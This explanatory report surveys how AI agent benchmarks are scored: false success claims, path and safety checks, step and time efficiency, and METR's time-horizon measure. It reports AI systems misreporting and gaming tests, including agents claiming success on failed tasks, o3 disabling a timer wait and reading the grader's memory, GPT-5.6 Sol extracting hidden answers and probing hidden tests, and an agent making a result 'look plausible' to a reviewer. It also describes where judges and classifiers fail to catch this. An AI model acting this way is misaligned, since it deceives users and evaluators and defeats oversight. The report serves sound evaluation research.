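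Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed, using 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a claim of success, which is 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The 6% figure also depends on how often agents fail. The share of failures with such a claim was 45% on airline tasks, 47% on retail and 3% on telecom. Telecom customers have their own tools and can check what happened, which may explain the low rate, although one domain isn't enough to be sure. By model, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

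Advani identified these claims by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully". This search can't distinguish a false claim from a true report of the wrong action. An agent that cancels a ticket it should have left alone, then reports that it successfully cancelled the ticket, fails the task and matches the search. An agent that did the task correctly but was marked as failing because the answer key was wrong can also match. Human readers agreed with 91.5% of 200 labels, so the rates are probably roughly accurate if those readers compared each claim with the tool calls.

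A second test avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record (76%). *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 665 of 949 failed runs (70%), for tests in which software between the agent and its tools could alter the calls. Those agents may have sent the right command and never checked what the computer received.

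Language models were poor at detecting the false claims. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, and rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Reviewing the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the reviewed runs would be false alarms, and an agent could learn to avoid the wording the classifier relies on.

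Advani counts only failed runs and Cao and colleagues count only passed ones, so no run can appear in both totals, although the same behaviour can. Cao and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which GPT-5 promised an action, got the customer's agreement and never made the tool call. If the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, such a run passes, and only a check of execution consistency detects the missing call.

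### Path checks inside a benchmark

Evaluators can avoid some of the judge's errors by writing the path requirements into each task. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, give tasks milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent must switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and then send the message. A program finds the best match between the run and the milestones that respects the required order, and gives it a similarity from 0 to 1. The score is

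score = milestone similarity × (1 if the run hit no minefield, otherwise 0)

ToolSandbox uses minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. If the agent has no way to find the current time, for example, any call that calculates a time difference must use an invented value, and the run scores 0. Such rules can reward inaction. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although Mistral-7B's overall score was 29.8 and GPT-4o's was 73.0. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral-7B's high score to its failure to call tools when it should. They also say that ToolSandbox doesn't address mandatory confirmation, so the six-call run would get full marks on milestones for the lookups, the cancellation and the refund.

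*CORE*, which is separate from CORE-Bench, describes each task as a finite automaton, a map of states and the moves allowed between them. In the airline example, "cancel" could be allowed only from a state in which the customer has confirmed. One of CORE's five measures is a harmful-call rate. If the airline classed unconfirmed changes as harmful, two of the six calls would count, giving a rate of one third. A map of valid paths, like a fixed sequence of calls, may omit a good path. A list of forbidden events is less likely to exclude one because it allows everything else.

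Formal rules about an agent's steps can also reveal correct answers that are weak evidence of skill at using tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks trajectories against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A must come before B". On some tasks, agents followed the required steps but still answered incorrectly. Large models often answered correctly without grounding the answer in the required steps. Many of these answers seem to have come from what the models had learned in training rather than from the tools.

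Claw-Eval, a suite of 300 tasks by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, collects three separate kinds of evidence. The harness records the run, each simulated service logs the requests it receives, and a snapshot captures the environment after the agent stops. The grading scripts and reference answers enter the agent's workspace only at that point, so the agent can't copy an answer file as agents did on GAIA. The score for a run is

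score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety multiplies the rest of the score, so an agent that sends an email during a task that only allowed sorting emails can score zero. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after an injected error.

Ye and colleagues compared their grader with a language model that had the transcript and the grading code but not the service logs or the snapshots. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grader found, or 44% (95% interval 28% to 63%). It also missed 15 of 118 robustness problems. The lack of logs probably wasn't the main reason it missed safety violations, because the full grader found them by matching text in the arguments of tool calls, which the model could also see. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using programs to check exact rules than for collecting separate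 logs.

The formula defines robustness as 1 when no tool fails, and the main experiments injected no errors. Any safe run therefore started with a score of 0.2, even if the agent accomplished nothing, and could reach the pass mark of 0.75 with a completion score of about 0.69.

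## OSWorld-MCP and the number of steps to completion

An agent can complete a task correctly and within the rules but take too long to be useful. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they expect a person with basic computer skills to do in under 30 seconds. Speed is easy to record, but interpreting a low number requires knowing the unit and which runs the average includes.

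### Clicking or calling a tool

In OSWorld, agents mostly operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) adds 158 tools that an agent can call instead, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen but only one tool call. Reviewers judged that the tools make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient and don't help with the other 111.

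The benchmark reports three measures. Task accuracy is the share of tasks completed. The other two are

tool invocation rate = (nₜ + n_g) / (Nₜ + N_g)

average completion steps = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Here Nₜ is the number of tasks where a tool helps, and nₜ is how many of those the agent completed with a tool. N_g is the number of tasks where no tool helps, and n_g is how many of those it completed without one. Sᵢ is the number of steps the agent took on task i. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

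| Agent | Accuracy, screen only | Accuracy with tools | Tool invocation rate | Steps, screen only | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 29.5% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 29.0% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 21.5% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
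| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 10.9% | 30.5 | 37.2 |

Agent-S2.5 is a harness that runs o3 together with a second model that locates items on the screen. It solved about twice as many tasks as o3 did in the standard harness, in about half the steps.

The tool invocation rate counts only successful runs, so it cannot exceed accuracy. Claude completed 43.3% of tasks and had a tool invocation rate of 36.3%, which means it took the recommended route in 84% of the tasks it completed. The low rate therefore mainly reflects failed tasks, rather than the difficulty with using tools that Jia and colleagues infer from it. A poor choice of route may still have caused some of those failures. Counting only successful runs also helps explain why the rate rises with accuracy across models.

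The average of completion steps also includes runs that the agent never completed, so it depends heavily on the step limit. Without tools, o3 averaged 14.0 steps when the limit was 15 and 44.8 when the limit was 50.

Newer results conflict on whether the tools help. In *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six models on the 333 tasks that can be completed and found that tools lowered the accuracy of five. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 48.4%, and its average number of steps fell from 23.3 to 19.1. Only their own small model, ToolCUA-8B, gained from tools, reaching 46.8% in 14.9 steps. For Claude 4 Sonnet, their score with tools (43.5%) nearly matches that of Jia and colleagues, but their screen-only score is 47.7% instead of 40.1%. The disagreement about that model therefore comes mostly from the screen-only baseline, which the harness and the choice of tasks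 can both change.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, held the harness fixed on 309 of the tasks. The same tools raised accuracy by 4.0 points for a model that reasons before acting and lowered it by 5.9 points for its non-reasoning counterpart. The non-reasoning model ended 33.0% of its tasks by wrongly declaring success, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning model.

### Which runs the average includes

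Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks, which take at least 10 steps each, and five hard ones, which take at least 40 each. Three hypothetical agents solve the easy tasks in 10 steps each. Agent A solves each hard task in 40 steps. Agent B gives up on each hard task after 2 steps, and agent C keeps trying until it reaches the limit of 50 steps.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, successes only |
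|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 30 | 10 |

The average over all runs makes B look four times as fast as A because B gives up early. The average over successes makes both B and C look faster than A because they solve only easy tasks. Dividing total steps by the number of solved tasks doesn't fix this, since B still needs 12 steps per solved task and A needs 25. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that all three solved, where they tie.

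Real agents can also take fewer steps while solving fewer tasks. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave a small model access to the command line on OSWorld. Its average fell from 31.6 steps to 22.1 and its accuracy from 38.8% to 18.4%, which they attribute to early failure. A version of the same model trained only to use the screen also averaged 22.1 steps but solved 50.4% of the tasks. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools instead of a relevant selection, its steps fell from 11.4 to 8.8 and its accuracy from 20.5% to 15.5%.

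Benchmarks differ in which runs they average over. *MobileWorld* (2025), a test of agents on phones, averages over all runs, while *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, includes only successful runs in its efficiency score. For three of the web agents, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, so excluding failures leaves out much of the time users would spend waiting.

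*TIDE* (2026) plots the share of tasks solved within the first t turns and measures the area under that curve instead of using either average, so an agent gains no credit by giving up early. In a simulated household, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of the tasks, but Gemini had the larger area (62.9 against 59.0) because it tended to solve them in fewer turns.

### Success weighted by path length

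Robotics researchers met the same problem with robots that had to find their way through buildings. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends multiplying success by the efficiency of the route:

score = S × l / max(p, l)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path taken. In the invented example, A scores 1 on average, and B and C score 0.5 each.

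The six-call run at the airline desk succeeded, and the shortest valid sequence has four calls, so the run scores 1 × 4/6, or 0.67. Without the final lookup it would have scored 4/5, so the measure penalises an agent for checking its work. Skipping the confirmation does not lower the score. If a request for confirmation counted as a step, the shortest valid path would have five steps and the run would score 5/6, because it would be rewarded for leaving that step out.

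The formula requires a known shortest path, which researchers often take from people. For all 369 OSWorld tasks, Abhyankar and colleagues wrote down the fewest steps they thought a person would need. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many. The best agent succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but scored only 15.6% on a related measure that also accounts for the number of steps. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, OpenAI's web agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents took about as many as the reference. Operator explored more, whereas the others committed to one route and often got stuck. The comparison covers only tasks the agents completed, so the other agents' lower ratios may partly reflect easier tasks.

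*Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks whose shortest paths are unknown, divides each task's score by the number of steps. This can reward an agent for stopping halfway. An agent that scores 50 out of 100 in 10 steps gets 5 points per step, while one that scores 100 in 30 steps gets 3.3.

Path-weighted scores are hard to compare between benchmarks. As *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out, short paths leave little room for error. One wasted call halves the score on a one-call task but lowers it by only 5% on a twenty-call task. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path may not be the fastest for robots, which lose time on tight turns. The same point applies to an agent choosing between one slow tool and three quick ones.

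*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to tool calls. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, and its designers rename, split and merge the tools over six versions. For each version, a program searches the available tools for the combination that completes the task in the fewest calls. A second search minimises cost, using a language model's rating of each tool from 1 to 10.

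| Agent | Success | Path efficiency in calls | Efficiency of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness | 42.3% | 26.9% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 25.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 13.5% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 19.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 23.1% | 73% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved slightly more tasks than GLM-5.2 but took many more steps. The last column divides path efficiency by success rate, giving the average efficiency over successful tasks. GPT-5.5 without Codex looks most efficient by this measure, but GPT-5.5 with Codex solved ten percentage points more of the tasks. If those additional tasks needed more trial and error, they would lower the ratio even if Codex made no unnecessary calls on the others.

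A run on Δτ-Bench succeeds if it makes all the required database changes, even if it also makes others. An agent that cancels the right booking and then another customer's would pass, and the extra call would only lower its path efficiency.

### Steps, time, tokens and money

Papers count steps differently. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) counts each model response as one step, although a response can contain several tool calls and one call can carry out a batch of actions. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts calls separately from turns, but treats a shell command that does several things as one call. In HybridCUA, one step can include several clicks. Chen and colleagues report that their trained model needs 0.9 fewer steps than ToolCUA-8B, but this difference could come entirely from grouping several actions into one step.

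Elapsed time also has several definitions. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the wait for a model's first token, the time per token after that, the time for one full step, and the time from the start of the task to its success or failure. Only the last includes everything a user waits for. It can change when a provider's servers are busy, even if the agent behaves the same way.

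Abhyankar and colleagues timed two harnesses on a task that required creating a restricted user account. Agent S2 took 50 steps and over 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long, because at each step it requests several plans in parallel and has another model choose between them. The step count doesn't include those extra requests. Across 39 tasks, model calls for planning, reflecting and judging took most of the time, while screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions took only a few percent. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to read a growing history, so halving the number of steps can more than halve the time.

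Token counts depend on how much history the harness keeps. Fan and colleagues tested a reasoning model with tools, and it processed about 337,000 tokens per task when the harness kept the last four screenshots and 226,000 when it kept two. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 30.6% with the shorter history. Training the model with the shorter history removed this loss, so the drop came more from the unfamiliar history length than from missing information.

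Monetary cost combines token counts with each provider's prices, and it can also depend heavily on the harness. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven harnesses on one software task. The two without an MCP client cost 5 to 28 times less than the five widely used ones. In the main tests, agents with MCP tools and agents with a command line failed equally often, but failures accounted for 12.9% of spending on MCP runs and 2.2% on command-line runs. Averaging cost over successful runs alone would miss this difference.

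The efficiency results that Cao and colleagues collected on τ-bench show how far these units can diverge.

| Domain | Model | Seconds | Turns | Tool calls | Tokens | Judged efficiency | Required actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 123.6 | 23.9 | 7.8 | 71,200 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 29.4 | 23.8 | 6.6 | 69,600 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 29.3 | 27.6 | 7.9 | 89,200 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
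| Airline | GPT-5 | 146.7 | 23.1 | 8.7 | 67,000 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 50.2 | 23.2 | 7.0 | 73,100 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 25.6 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 69,300 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Cao and colleagues describe GPT-5 as four to five times slower than the others, although the ratios run from 2.9 to 5.7. On the airline tasks, the models took nearly the same number of turns, so the gap comes from the time per turn, about 6 seconds for GPT-5 and about 1 second for Mistral. GPT-5 may have reasoned for longer, or its provider may have been slower. The token totals don't show which, because they combine the text a model reads with the text it writes, and writing takes much longer per token.

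GPT-5 also had the highest judged efficiency, meaning the fewest redundant or irrelevant calls, even though Kimi made fewer calls overall. Kimi made fewer calls partly because it left out required actions, which expltains roughly a third of the difference on the retail tasks and a quarter on the airline tasks. A comparison with the expected actions confirmed 60 of the 67 calls that the judge flagged as unnecessary, although GPT-5 was again judging its own runs.

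### When the clock is the target

An implausibly short run can be a sign of exploitation. For example, an agent that opens an answer file on GAIA skips all the research. But a skilled agent may also take fewer steps than the reference, as when one tool call replaces four steps on the screen. Success weighted by path length hides both cases because it gives every path shorter than the reference a score of 1. Reporting p/l without the cap would reveal them, and someone could then read the runs with a ratio below 1. This would still miss slow exploits, such as a long search for the grader's files.

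The problem is worse when speed is itself the score, because an agent can raise its score by interfering with the timer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Such a processor works in the background, so the timer has to wait for the processor to finish before stopping. o3's code disabled this wait. It also searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. The program therefore appeared to produce correct results almost instantly.

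On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a task with a reward hacking rate of almost 100%, in which the agent must speed up a script that trains a model without changing the resulting model beyond a set tolerance. Scoring on speed may not be the main cause, since METR notes that agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench and that its tasks may be harder than others. Outside METR's tests, *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* also reports a growing number of exploits on GSO, a benchmark where agents try to make real software run faster.

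METR found many of these runs by looking for unusually high scores and reading the runs by hand. It compared this method with using a language model to look for cheating in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two exploits, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. Many exploit attempts also fail, and those don't produce suspicious scores.

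Evaluators can make the clock harder to manipulate by running it in a separate process that the agent's code can't change, and by checking the output on fresh inputs after the timer stops. They can also calculate a minimum plausible time, since a program that finishes before the hardware could have read its input can't have done the work.

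## METR's time horizon and the scoring of exploited tasks

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is also expressed in hours and minutes. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

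METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so it can put models released years apart on one graph. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. However, if a model exploits many tasks, its horizon can depend mainly on how METR scores the exploited runs.

### From human times to a horizon

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times these people take when they succeed. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average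 would be 2.5. The next step uses a logarithmic scale, on which two hours is halfway between one and four.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that people typically made about four attempts per task, but that for 29% of the tasks METR had too few successes or no valid times and used an expert's value for the task's length instead.

The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones:

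ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the left side falls each time the length doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is 0, so the 50% horizon is h = 2^(α/β). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the same curve in a form that makes other points easy to find:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b = β / ln 2

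For the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then (t/h)ᵇ = 1/4, which gives

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/b)

If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of h/99, or less than five minutes. If b is 0.6, so that success falls more slowly with length, the 80% horizon is only 48 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

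A 50% success rate at a given length is an average over tasks, some of which an agent may always solve or always fail. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs of all the agents by agent and task, and found that every run had the same result in 83% of the groups. The fitted curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task are therefore much less informative than one run of each of six tasks.

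This agreement between runs also makes the agents more reliable than one would expect from the 50% figure. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which pass^4 is 50% is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be 5.3 times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and b were 1.

Zhao shows that the curve alone is not enough to show how an agent's chance of still being on track falls during one long run. If b is at most 1, the curve could come from tasks that differ in difficulty but each carry a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, or from tasks on which the risk rises as the work proceeds. To see what happens within a task, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same first steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps in all four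 experiments, and longer lists in the prompt had the largest effect. A long task can therefore be harder than the same steps done separately. METR's definition allows for this, since it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Three ways to count an exploited run

After the runs finish, METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspected exploitation. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle their scores. A passing run that isn't flagged still counts as a pass, so if the reviewers' verdicts are right, the true number of exploits is at least the number detected.

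METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. This definition may be narrower than CAISI's, since the agent that wrote out the published sorting network did neither.

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, but it could also discard the run or count it as a success. Suppose an agent makes ten runs, of which four pass legitimately, three pass through an exploit and three fail. The success rate is 40% (4/10) if METR counts the exploits as failures, 57% (4/7) if it discards them, and 70% (7/10) if it counts them as successes.

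An evaluator usually wants to know how often the agent would have passed without the exploit. If x of the three exploited runs would have passed without it, that rate is (4 + x)/10. Counting the exploited runs as failures assumes that x is 0, which biases the estimate downwards because an agent that copies an answer may also have been able to work it out. Counting them as successes assumes that x is 3, which biases the estimate upwards unless the agent could have solved all three.

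Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have solved the exploited tasks as often as the others, or 1.7 times out of three. That rate is probably too high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. If agents exploit the tasks they find hardest, the remaining runs cover easier tasks, on average, than the full set.

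The range from 40% to 70% also depends on the reviewers having caught every exploit. If one of the four passes counted as honest was actually an exploit, the lower limit falls to 30%. The most direct way to narrow the range is to close the exploits and rerun the tasks.

The scoring rule should depend on what the score is used for. For a customer who wants finished work, an exploited run is a failure, even if the agent could have completed the task legitimately. But when an evaluator wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, counting exploits as failures can make a capable model look weak if it cheats often.

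The differences grow when the success rates are used to calculate a time horizon. Suppose the ten runs were on tasks that take people 16 hours, and the agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 10 hours if the exploits count as failures, 24 hours if they are discarded and 91 hours if they count as successes. The highest success rate is less than twice the lowest, but the longest horizon is almost nine times the shortest. This is because a small change in the curve's slope moves the 50% point a long way along the time axis, where each step is a doubling.

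### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| Exploited runs | Success rate in the invented set | Horizon in the invented set | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
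|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 40% | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 57% | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | 70% | 91 hours | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

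METR concluded that none of the three figures robustly measured the model's capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment is plausible, but it relies partly on the developer's own results, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review.

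METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, but warned that later models might learn to evade detection. Under the standard rule, a model that cheated just as often but hid it better would get a longer horizon.

GPT-5.4, which METR added to its graph in April 2026, is a milder case. gentic.news reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours if exploited runs count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes, a factor of 2.3. The report is second-hand and describes the horizon as how long a model can work on its own, a misreading METR warns against. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4 falls well below Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, when exploited runs count as failures, and slightly above it when they count as successes.

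Even that comparison is uncertain, because Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes both figures for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours also follows the standard rule, so comparing it with GPT-5.4's 13 hours would give only GPT-5.4 credit for its exploits.

### Exploits on long tasks

Other agents have cheated too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

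The share is a percentage of apparent successes, not of all runs. In the invented set, it would be three out of seven, or 43%, although only 30% of the runs contained an exploit. If agents appeared to succeed in half their long runs and 16% of those successes were exploits, counting the exploits as failures would lower the success rate to 42%. That correction would be modest in the middle of the curve but can be large near the end, where METR has few other results to determine the slope.

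The figure is a minimum partly because some agents try to make an exploited solution look honest. The same summary describes a case from an Anthropic system card in which an agent widened a confidence interval to make its solution "look plausible" to a human reviewer. Someone who read only the final answer could miss this.

### Too few tasks above 16 hours

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more. Six runs of each task would give 30 results, but these may provide little more information than five independent results because repeated runs of a task often have the same outcome.

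Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. METR added the notice when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are extrapolations beyond any task METR ran.

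Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than the suite grew. By March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

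### The mix of tasks

A horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about the original version, points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and that many of these were cybersecurity contests. Because descriptions of the tasks are public, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. The model would solve the tasks honestly, so this would not be exploitation by the agent, but the horizon would overstate the model's ability at other software work.

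METR's expansion of the suite partly addresses this criticism. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to exploit or the scoring was wrong. Each range now has more tasks, so any single type of task has less influence. However, all 73 additions came from HCAST, the collection whose descriptions the essay uses.

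The expansion also showed how much the estimates depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR changed its harness software at the same time, but that explains little of the difference. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new. METR accepts that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

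Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that defeats most people can look short if the few who succeed are quick. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) takes failed attempts into account, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. METR points to a bias in the opposite direction from the one caused by excluding failures. Its testers know less about a project than the people who normally work on it, so its times probably overstate how long an expert would take.

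Equal ratios on the scale also do not necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better on all twelve measures they tried. They also see no reason why longer tasks should follow the line fitted to current ones, which is a further problem for estimates of 71 or 270 hours.

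Another objection is that tasks with automatic scoring are unlike ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't directly test METR's measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, since no agent can reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be done. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

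METR agrees with much of the objection. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messy tasks and under holistic grading, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different horizon lengths. A two-hour horizon on its suite therefore describes performance on self-contained, automatically scored technical tasks that a newcomer to the project could do in two hours.

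### Estimates since August 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The rest of the title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

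In one new task, the model designs an evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. They found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. With human judges, there is no scoring program for the model to exploit, but trends are harder to establish, and Matt Putz of METR expects this to remain so.

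In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on the model's performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview.

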